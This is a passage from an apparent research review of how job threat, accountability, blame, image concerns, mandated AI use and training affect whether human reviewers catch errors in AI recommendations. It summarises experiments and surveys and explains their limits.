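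*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) found that people felt more threatened by help from AI when they had not asked for it. Unrequested help from a person had the same effect, and the increase in threat was larger. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help and expected it to be less useful. Many review systems show a recommendation whether or not the reviewer asks for one, so reviewers who feel threatened could reject good advice. But the experiments varied the kind of help, not the feeling of threat, so something else about unrequested help may have made people less willing to accept it.

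Outside medicine, *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of one company. Employees who felt that AI reduced their control over their work were slightly more likely to use it, perhaps because people notice the loss of control only once they start using the tools. Those who feared a loss of status were slightly less likely to use it, but that difference could be due to chance. The threats and job characteristics together explained only about 3% of the variation in how often employees used AI, and the survey did not measure whether they used it well.

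### Disengagement and compliance at work

The best evidence that a perceived threat to their jobs leads workers to disengage comes from Gallup surveys that questioned the same workers repeatedly. Makridis found that when workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job, they scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on engagement and 0.18 standard deviations higher on burnout than when they did not. They were also about four percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job.

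Comparing the same people at different times rules out the explanation that gloomy workers are both more fearful and less engaged. It doesn't rule out events that affect both fear and engagement, such as a bad year for the company or a new manager. Engagement is also a general measure of how people feel about their work. A nurse who has lost enthusiasm for the employer may still check a dose carefully because a patient could be harmed. Lower engagement seems more likely to mean less checking in routine work where mistakes have no visible victim.

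Managers may be able to reduce the fear. Workers who strongly agreed that they were respected, or that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, were six to seven percentage points less likely to worry about displacement. The link between good management and lower fear was strongest among frequent AI users. These are associations too. Employers who treat staff well may also be less likely to replace them, which would give their workers less reason to worry.

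Some surveys suggest a much more hostile reaction than disengagement, but their headline figures need careful interpretation. The best known, from April 2026, covered 2,400 knowledge workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe, half of them senior executives. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, conducted it with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Lichtenberg reports that 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy.

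The survey defined sabotage very broadly. The definition included deliberately producing poor work to make AI look ineffective, which could damage oversight, but also refusing to use the company's tools, using unapproved AI tools and entering company information into public ones. An employee who does the last two may be an AI enthusiast with little regard for the rules. Of those who admitted to sabotage, 30% said fear for their jobs was the main reason, or about 9% of all employees. The survey does not show how many of that 9% did anything that would affect the review of an AI's decisions.

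In a June 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers by Software Finder, a website that helps businesses choose software, 13% admitted to having faked AI use, appearing to use a tool while doing the task by hand. This is slight evidence that some workers comply only for show. This kind of compliance would not produce the errors in the earlier table, because the worker isn't following the AI. If a reviewer did the same, the employer's records would show a person checking the AI's recommendations when that person had decided each case alone.

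## Accountability and legal liability

A reviewer whose job is safe may still worry about being blamed for a bad decision. Accountability means expecting to justify a decision or answer for its result. Employers often use it to keep reviewers careful, for example by requiring a signature, though this can also make people feel controlled. The risk of blame gives reviewers a reason to check the AI's work, but it can also make following the AI the safest choice for them.

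### Why having to answer for a decision might help

Dell'Acqua's model of checking shows how blame could work. In the earlier example, investigating a case cost the reviewer 0.1, a right decision was worth 1, and the reviewer stopped investigating once the AI's error rate fell to 8%. Now suppose that accepting a wrong answer also brings a penalty, *B*. The reviewer investigates when

*p* > *C* / (1 + *B*),

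where *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong and *C* is the cost of investigating. With a penalty of 0.5 the threshold drops from 10% to about 6.7%, so the reviewer starts checking again. But the penalty counts only if someone discovers the mistake. If the employer finds out about one accepted error in four, the expected penalty is 0.125, the threshold rises to about 8.9%, and the reviewer goes back to accepting everything.

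Under process accountability, people expect to justify to their employer how they reached a decision, while under outcome accountability they answer for the result, however they got there. For example, a recruiter held accountable for process might have to explain which parts of a résumé they compared with the AI's summary. One held accountable for outcomes would have to answer for how well the new employee performed.

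Psychologists have generally preferred to hold people accountable for how they make decisions (process accountability) rather than for the results. Answering for results can make people anxious without telling them how to do better, and it punishes bad luck along with bad judgement. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found some evidence against this view. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, for how well they followed forecasting guidelines, for both, or for neither. One question was whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others, and those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, by a margin that grew over time. However,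 the forecasters who answered for their methods shared information that was more useful to other people.

Unlike forecasters, many reviewers never learn whether they were right, so they can't adjust. A recruiter, for example, seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Holding reviewers accountable for their process may then be the only practical option, but it can become a formality. Chang and colleagues note that people who answer for their methods tend to follow standard practice, which protects them if the result is bad. Having to give reasons may also do little to improve accuracy. In two experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017), having to justify judgements on randomly chosen trials changed neither participants' accuracy nor how they reached their judgements, though it made them less confident.

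Holding workers accountable for outcomes may not lead them to check AI output if checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a rational worker whose institution judges results but does not bear the worker's effort. In the model, a tiny difference in two workers' ability to verify AI output may lead one to check it and the other to delegate too much, even though neither has a psychological bias.

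### Students and pilots in simulated flight

The first experiments on accountability and automation bias came from aviation research. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the errors that accountability would need to prevent. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

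Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, even though they did not think the aid was infallible. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. Overall, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

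In a flight simulation experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who did not. In an earlier study, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported that people who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to the bias in a simulated cockpit.

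The same researchers got less encouraging results with professional pilots. Imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

The researchers did not randomise how accountable pilots felt, so this feeling may not be what made them check more carefully. A conscientious pilot probably feels more accountable and also checks more instruments, whatever the employer demands. Imposed accountability may also have added little for pilots because they already answer for their passengers' lives. Students taking part for course credit have much less at stake, so asking them to justify their performance could make a bigger difference.

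The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. This is a problem for any employer who asks reviewers to explain their decisions afterwards, because a reviewer could sincerely report having checked evidence that was not there.

### Legal responsibility in a hiring task

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether telling people about their legal responsibility makes them check an AI's hiring recommendations. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, played HR professionals filling two jobs. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the software had failed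 to recognise an academic title.

All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check the information. A second group read that European data-protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the selection and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. The researchers also varied the display, showing either a single matching score or separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

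| Average per participant | Basic information | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds reading interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking. The reminder of responsibility did not significantly increase any of them, although participants who read it reported feeling more responsible. Neither message significantly improved participants' choices. The single score reduced the time participants spent on the first page but had no clear effect on how closely they examined the applicants or whom they chose.

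Even the benefit of the warning is uncertain. The warned group scored significantly higher than the basic-information group on only four of the experiment's 18 measures of checking. In both tasks, the warned group spent less time on average on the pages that summarised each applicant's background. The warning made people more satisfied with their decisions, which they rated 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7 in the basic-information group, but it did not measurably improve their choices.

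The null result for responsibility is not strong evidence either. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences, and most participants chose well without an extra message. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in a laboratory already expect to be evaluated, which would weaken the contrast between the groups. They also cite earlier findings that accountability improves performance when people answer for their decision process but not when they answer for the outcome. But their instructions told participants to expect questions about their reasoning, so that explanation does not fit this experiment well.

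Participants who opened more of the detailed pages chose more suitable applicants. This may be because checking helps, or because careful people both check more and choose better. If checking helps, the comparison suggests that telling reviewers what can go wrong is better than telling them that they are responsible. For example, a warning about an unrecognised academic title would give a recruiter something specific to look for.

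### When a company calls its AI an employee

Accountability can also weaken if reviewers see the AI as responsible for its own mistakes. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility among managers in human resources and finance in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Of the 1,261 managers they surveyed, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on charts of its staff or workflows. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes one manager who worked with an agent called Kevin. When something went wrong, people there asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

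About a week after the survey, the researchers gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. HR managers checked job descriptions and finance managers checked budgets. Managers in each field saw the same documents, but the introduction attributed them either to an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The analysis covers 813 managers, of whom 713 submitted documents that the researchers could score.

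The label made no statistically significant difference across the whole sample. Managers caught about 41% of the errors when they believed the drafts came from an AI tool, and about the same share under the other labels. The results that attracted attention come from the subgroup of managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts. In the table, each figure for the AI employee is the average for the AI tool plus the researchers' estimated effect.

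| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The 16% reduction in error catching reported in the abstract is a fall in F1, a score that combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of their flags that were correct. The share of errors caught fell by about 19%, so *u*, the share of errors missed, rose from 63% to 70%. Requests for review rose by 22 percentage points, or 44% of the original rate.

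If the subgroup made up 23% of the final sample, it contained about 190 people, or about 60 per label. The effects on error catching and review requests differ significantly from those among other managers, but the shift in responsibility is significant only at the 10% level. The label was assigned at random, so it can explain differences within the subgroup, but the presence of AI agents on the chart was not random. Firms that had them were larger, and their managers tended to be less senior and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by industry, firm size or daily AI use, but other differences between the firms could still matter.

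The introductions also differed in how long the AI had been in use, not just in the label. The AI tool was introduced as one that managers had "recently started using", while the AI employee, ALEX-3, was introduced as having worked on their team for six months. Some managers may have checked ALEX-3 less because it seemed to have a longer record.

In a New York Times article that The Star republished as *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles speculated that managers don't see an AI employee's mistakes as their responsibility and can instead blame the company's technical team or the executives who wanted AI employees. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) warns more generally that people who treat an AI as the decision-maker may feel entitled to follow it without much scrutiny. The managers' answers fit this explanation, but the researchers asked about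 responsibility after the review, so the answers can't show that feeling less responsible caused the missed errors.

In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles describes managers as "kicking it down the road", but their requests for further review may partly reflect doubts about their own work. When a second review was free, almost everyone asked for one. In the version that produced the 44% figure, a request earned managers a small reward if they had caught fewer than half the errors and a penalty if they had caught more. A request was therefore partly a bet that they had done badly, and many had. Under the AI-employee label, the subgroup's decisions about whether to ask matched their performance about 17 percentage points more often. Perhaps they checked less carefully and knew it. That would weaken oversight at the first stage, but it would do less harm if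 a second reviewer is available and takes the job seriously.

The full draft, from March 2026, is marked preliminary. It dates the experiment to January 2025, but the trial registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), gives January 2026, so the year in the draft is probably an error. The public part of the registration does not mention comparing firms with and without AI agents on their charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public, so it is hard to tell whether the researchers had planned this comparison. HCAMag reports that a version released in July has the same 16% figure for the subgroup. A summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article by members of the same team, gives 18% without mentioning that the figure applies only to a minority of managers.

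Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each AI agent a human owner who is accountable for its work and setting minimum standards for review. The experiment did not test either recommendation.

### How blame can encourage compliance

Reviewers who do expect blame may still follow the AI, if following it is easier to defend. Suppose a reviewer faces blame *F* for accepting a recommendation that proves wrong and blame *R* for rejecting one that proves right. In a yes/no decision, the expected blame is *p* × *F* for accepting and (1 − *p*) × *R* for rejecting, where *p* is again the probability that the AI is wrong. A reviewer who wants to minimise blame rejects the recommendation only if

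*p* > *R* / (*R* + *F*).

If wrongly accepting a recommendation and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, a reviewer trying to avoid blame will reject any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings three times as much blame as a mistaken acceptance, the reviewer needs to be 75% sure that the AI is wrong before overriding it. A reviewer who is only 60% sure will accept the recommendation against their own judgement. This has the same effect on errors as showy compliance, even if the reviewer has no trust in AI. Colleagues or managers who can see each override may add to the pressure to accept.

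Alex Albright's study of Kentucky bail judges, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests that this kind of protection affects real decisions. Judges are more likely to be blamed for releasing a defendant who commits a violent crime before trial than for detaining one who would have stayed out of trouble, because only the first mistake is visible. Albright compared decisions made with and without an algorithmic recommendation and found that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to the recommendation shifting some of the blame for a bad release from the judge to the algorithm.

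The judges' motives are inferred from their decisions, and some may have complied because they found the recommendations persuasive. The extra compliance could improve decisions if fear of blame had been leading judges to detain people needlessly and the recommendations reduced that fear. It would do harm where the algorithm wrongly recommended release.

Doctors have to consider how a jury would see their choice to follow or reject an AI's advice. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had followed or rejected its advice. Doctors who followed a recommendation for standard care were less exposed to liability than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected an unusual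 recommendation and gave standard care got no similar protection.

In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the problem and the radiologist had disagreed. For the brain bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient in that situation, compared with half when the AI had missed it too. Participants were more forgiving of a radiologist who had overruled the AI if they were told how often it raised false alarms.

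A radiologist who knew of these results would have a reason to accept the AI's alarms even when they looked false. Accepting them would catch some real cases but also send more healthy patients for tests. The radiologist would have much less reason to search for problems the AI had not flagged. The results come from individuals giving opinions on short written cases, while real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive legal instructions and deliberate together. Every case ended in harm, so the experiments can't show how often doctors would face a claim.

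Whether following the AI protects a reviewer from blame also depends on who will judge the decision. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who are held accountable may try to anticipate what their audience prefers, which can lead to worse decisions. A reviewer whose manager distrusts algorithms could reject sound advice to avoid blame, the same reason another reviewer accepts bad advice.

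### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes reviewers take the blame for a failure whether or not they followed the AI. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator who had little control over the technology absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Early accounts of both accidents stressed operator error, although the automation and the design of the controls had made the situation hard to understand.

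In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants divided responsibility for an accident among a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer. They blamed drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants considered a supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, and they considered the other parties connected with the system less responsible. Adding a human overseer may therefore move blame away from the company that built or bought the AI, even if the overseer could not have prevented the harm.

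The concept draws attention to unfair blame but does not establish that blame is unfair in a particular case. The safety driver and the company could both have been at fault when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company, which seems to fit the concept, but investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. Blame also does not always fall on the nearest person. Some managers in Wiles and colleagues' study shifted it to the AI, and in Tobia and colleagues' experiment, following the AI's standard advice protected the doctor.

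Elish writes about who takes the blame after an accident and does not predict how reviewers will behave beforehand. Someone who expects blame for every error might check more carefully, refuse the job or record a reason for every decision. If the reviewer has 20 seconds per case and no access to the underlying evidence, the threat of punishment cannot improve the check much and can only change which kind of mistake the reviewer prefers to risk.

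## When others can see how often a worker follows AI

Following an AI can affect a reviewer's reputation even when no decision has gone wrong. A manager who notices that a reviewer accepts nearly every recommendation may think them sensible, lazy or unsure of themselves. Worries about how others will judge one's use of AI, called image concerns, could in principle push reviewers toward the AI or away from it.

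### A labelling job on Upwork

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. All had experience in data annotation or similar jobs. Each received $10 to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. After each choice, the worker saw an AI's answer. If it differed from their own, they could switch to it or keep their first answer, but they could not pick a third. Almog truthfully told them that the AI was right 85% of the time.

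The workers knew that 30% of them would get a second session at double the pay, and that the offers would depend on scores from an HR specialist. Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see. For a third of the workers, the specialist would see only the share of their final answers that were correct. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Every worker knew what the specialist would see. They also knew the specialist had been told to favour whoever would be most accurate in another session of the same task, again with AI help, so they had no obvious reason to avoid the AI.

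In the table, the figures for visible reliance are the averages for the accuracy-only group plus Almog's estimated effects.

| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw AI reliance |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (all images) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

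Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible to others switched answers less often and got fewer images right. The two groups' first answers differed slightly, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Workers in either group would have scored 85% by accepting all of the AI's advice, and no worker was that accurate alone. With the AI's help, about 25% of workers scored above 85% when their reliance was private, compared with about 19% when it was visible.

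Visibility did not make workers better at choosing which advice to reject. In a simulation, Almog randomly reversed 14% of the accuracy-only group's switches. The group's gain from AI help fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the gain of the workers whose reliance was visible (20.3). The visible group's extra rejections therefore reduced the gain about as much as random ones would have. Most of these extra rejections were probably of good advice, since at least 78% of the accuracy-only group's switches must have been to the right answer to produce a 23.8-point gain.

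### What the workers feared

Almog expected workers to worry less if the specialist already thought well of them. Half of the workers whose reliance was visible therefore read that the specialist knew they had been carefully screened and had a good record on Upwork. The message did not help, as this half switched 4.6 points less often than the accuracy-only group and the other half switched 4.0 points less often, a difference well within chance. Some workers said the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. But the message was only one paragraph from a new employer, so staff who have worked with their employer for years might react differently.

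After the task, workers chose one of three compliments to appear in their public feedback on Upwork: that they worked hard, that they were skilled or that they had confidence in their own judgement. Only 11.9% of the accuracy-only group chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of the workers who learned that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Effort was still the most popular choice in both groups. Almog concludes that workers fear looking unsure of their own judgement. However, the instructions reminded the second group that heavy reliance might concern future employers, which may have caused some of this fear.

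Workers also rated each other lower for relying on AI. Almog asked 93 of those who returned for the second session to score 20 profiles of other workers, each showing accuracy and AI reliance. They could earn more if the people they rated highly did well in the next session. One extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about 1 point, and one extra point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Adopting three more AI answers therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than making one mistake did.

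This penalty may have been partly reasonable. If two workers both score 80%, the one who switched less was probably more accurate unaided, and might improve further by using the AI more. But the penalty does suggest that some people held the attitude that workers who expected a penalty had attributed to them.

### Embarrassment without money at stake

Almog's freelancers wanted another contract, but participants in an earlier experiment had no such motive. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) gave the same kind of task to 220 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They could earn a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct, and had to join a short video call to learn the result. Half also knew that the researcher on the call would compare their use of the AI with the average. The comparison did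 not affect their earnings, and they had no reason to expect to meet the researcher again.

Expecting the comparison lowered switching from 44.0% of images to 39.5%, and accuracy from 80.9% to 78.2%. Of the people who expected it, 42 of 110 said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of 110 in the other group. Accuracy fell by as much as in the Upwork experiment, although only a stranger's opinion was at stake.

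Almog estimates that when people kept their own answer instead of the AI's, they were right only about 25% of the time. The true figure was probably lower. The estimate assumes that the AI was right 85% of the time on these images, and since two different answers can't both be right, people could then have been right at most 15% of the time.

White participants barely reacted to the comparison, while participants from ethnic minorities cut their use of the AI sharply. If this pattern held generally, monitoring reliance would put minority workers at a disadvantage. But the analysis was exploratory, and the larger Upwork experiment found no such difference.

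### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Professionals can also think less of colleagues who use AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, to rate a fictional physician who prescribed a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician one of three versions of the case, all with the same prescription.

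| Physician's use of generative AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| To verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| As the main aid in making the decision | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The clinicians saw some value in AI. They gave it 4.3 out of 7 for helping to make an assessment accurate, and 5.0 for a version customised for their own hospital system. A physician could therefore expect colleagues to approve of the technology and still rate them lower for using it. Using AI only for verification reduced the penalty by about half, but in that case the AI checks the physician, which is the reverse of human oversight.

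The clinicians were volunteers from one hospital system who responded in August and September 2024, and they judged a written case instead of a colleague they knew. The physician who did not use AI also had no other help, so the low ratings might partly reflect a dislike of seeking help. Other research suggests that using AI carries an extra penalty. In four experiments with 4,439 people, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that people who use AI at work expect worse evaluations and receive them. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that participants rated employees who used generative AI as lazier and less competent than those who used other tools or help. The penalty disappeared when the task clearly suited AI.

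The penalty for using AI may also fade as AI becomes ordinary. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or the author, but reviewers rated both lower when the author was labeled junior. Almost 98% of these engineers used AI to write code. An earlier study by Gai and colleagues did find a penalty at a Chinese technology company where only 41% of staff had adopted AI, and it came from reviewers who did not use AI.

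The Microsoft result rules out a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company, provided participants noticed the label. Butler and colleagues did not check whether each person noticed it, and it appeared in a short description above the code. Their experiment also concerned people who use AI to produce work. A reviewer who accepts every AI recommendation might still look careless, even in an office where everyone uses AI.

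### When reluctance harms decisions and when it could help

Almog's model of the labelling task shows how image concerns can lower accuracy. Suppose the worker and the AI disagree. Let *h* be the worker's confidence in their own answer and *a* the chance that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches when *h* is below *a*. A worker who expects a penalty for relying on AI switches only when

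*h* < *a* − *m*,

where *m* is the size of the penalty, expressed as the amount of accuracy the worker would give up to avoid it. If *a* is 85% and *m* is 10 points, the worker keeps any answer they are more than 75% sure of. Someone who is 80% sure then gives up five points of accuracy to look independent. A reward for relying on AI makes *m* negative and is just as distorting. With a reward worth 10 points, a worker who is 90% sure of their own answer would still switch, and would again lose five points.

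The model assumes that workers would use the AI perfectly if nobody were watching, but the accuracy-only group did not. They rejected the AI's answer in 36% of disagreements and would have done better if they had never rejected it, so a modest reward for following the AI might have helped them. A penalty for following it might similarly help people who rely too much on a poor AI, such as the participants in Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment who did not know that their adviser was right only 20% of the time.

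Indiscriminate reluctance to follow an AI helps only if the AI is very inaccurate. In a yes/no task, extra overrides made at random raise accuracy only if more than half of the recommendations the reviewer now accepts are wrong. For the reviewer in the earlier worked example, who misses 40% of errors and rejects 10% of correct recommendations, the AI would have to be wrong more than 69% of the time. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a needless override, random overrides reduce total harm once the AI is wrong more than about 31% of the time.

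Reluctance would be more useful if it led reviewers to look more carefully. Almog's freelancers spent about two seconds longer on each first answer when their reliance was visible (an effect of only borderline significance), but they were no more accurate, perhaps because looking longer at a blurred image seldom makes it clearer. Extra time might help a recruiter more if they used it to read the second page of a résumé, but neither of Almog's experiments used a task of that kind.

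### Employers who log overrides

Employers have good reasons to record how often reviewers override AI. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, recommends keeping a log of overrides and the reasons for them. According to Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, the regulator had earlier advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The regulator also said reviewers must be confident that they will not be penalised for overriding the AI.

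Almog's results suggest that such a flag could encourage overrides for show. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time, and the employer questions anyone who overrides less than 5% of its recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong, and a reviewer finds 12 of them. If the reviewer overrides only those 12, 992 decisions are right. To reach 50 overrides, the reviewer must reject about 38 more recommendations, nearly all of them correct. The reviewer would then appear to think independently, but only about 954 decisions would be right, compared with 980 if the AI had worked alone.

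Employers could follow Almog's accuracy-only condition by judging reviewers on their accuracy and keeping individual override rates from whoever decides on pay and contracts. This works only if someone can establish the right answers, at least for a sample of cases. Employers could also combine override figures across a team, which might reveal a faulty system without exposing individuals, although neither experiment tested this. Promising that the figures will not affect pay may not be enough, since the Prolific participants avoided the AI even when no money depended on how much they used it.

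Workers might feel less embarrassed if software monitored them instead of a person. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, a 2026 experiment on algorithmic assessment, participants whose writing an AI would assess appeared to use outside help twice as often as those whose writing a person would assess. The researchers inferred this from whether participants pasted in text. The result fits a fear of human judgement, but participants may also have thought that an AI was less likely to notice or object.

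### When managers reward AI use

Many workers instead face pressure to use AI. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees are exaggerating how much AI has helped them. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

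The rule got many people to try the assistant, but it also led to many pointless queries. Among employees who used it, 12% sent exactly 200 queries, and 31% of all queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The company later halved the target, and its branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare them. The lower target cut queries by about 30%. Repeated or non-work queries made up about 90% of the drop, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

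If an employer rewards reviewers for agreeing with an AI, they can earn the reward by approving decisions they believe are wrong. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and managers expect reviewers to agree with it at least 95% of the time. Even a reviewer who spots every error can override only 50 recommendations and still meet the target, so at least 50 errors go through.

NaviHealth, owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, reportedly set a target of this kind. Its algorithm predicts how long patients will need to stay in a nursing home. According to an Online Journalism Awards entry on an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, the company aimed to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and employees who did not comply risked losing their jobs. STAT described one prediction of 16.6 days, for which a 1% margin is about four hours. In STAT's articles,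 reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, a NaviHealth spokesperson said that the tool was only a guide and did not determine coverage.

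## Training, AI knowledge and experience

Employers can also try to improve oversight by teaching reviewers to do it better. Some laws require training, but the word covers several different things. A bank might give loan officers a general course on AI, put a notice on the screen saying that the software makes mistakes, or have staff practise on cases the software got wrong and then tell them which errors they missed. It might also rely on people who know lending well enough to judge an application unaided. Each should affect the two error rates differently:

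| Type of training | What it gives the reviewer | Errors missed (*u*) | Correct advice rejected (*o*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | An idea of what AI can and can't do | Lower if it reduces trust, higher if it increases trust | The reverse |
| Warning about errors | A reason for caution | Lower | Higher, unless extra checking settles the case |
| Practice with feedback on real failures | Knowledge of how this system goes wrong | Lower for the failures practised | Little change if checking reveals the truth |
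| Professional expertise | The ability to judge the case independently | Lower | Lower |

The reviewer in the earlier worked example misses 40 of 100 errors and rejects 90 of 900 correct recommendations, for an accuracy of 87%. If a warning makes this person more cautious but no more skilled, reducing the missed errors to 30 means rejecting about 50 more correct recommendations, and accuracy falls to 83%. Expertise can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. If it raised the reviewer's *d′* from about 1.5 to 2.5, they could miss only 20 errors and reject only 45 correct recommendations, for an accuracy of 93.5%.

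### Practising on the system's failures

Psychologists in Berlin have studied this kind of practice using a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid announces faults, diagnoses them and recommends repairs, and the operator can check each diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey told all 24 participants that the aid might fail, but only some experienced false diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. People who checked less were more likely to follow a false diagnosis. The researchers recommended exposing trainees to false diagnoses to reduce such errors, though not to eliminate them.

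A second experiment tested whether this caution carries over to other kinds of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analysed the results of 23 engineering students who had all been warned to cross-check the aid. During training, half of them also experienced two faults that the aid failed to announce, and the experimenter gave them feedback on the faults they detected. In the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed the first unannounced fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised. By the second unannounced fault, the gap had almost closed (22% against 18%), presumably because the students without practice had learned from the first.

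The practice did not make students less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. About 74% accepted one at the end of the session, with almost equal numbers in the two groups. Similarly, a recruiter who has practised spotting unsuitable applicants that an AI recommended may be no better at finding suitable ones it screened out. Suppose half of the errors in the worked example are of a type the reviewer has practised on, and practice cuts the share missed in that half from 40% to 10%. Overall, *u* falls only to 25%. If *o* stays the same, accuracy rises to 88.5%, still below the 90% the AI would score alone.

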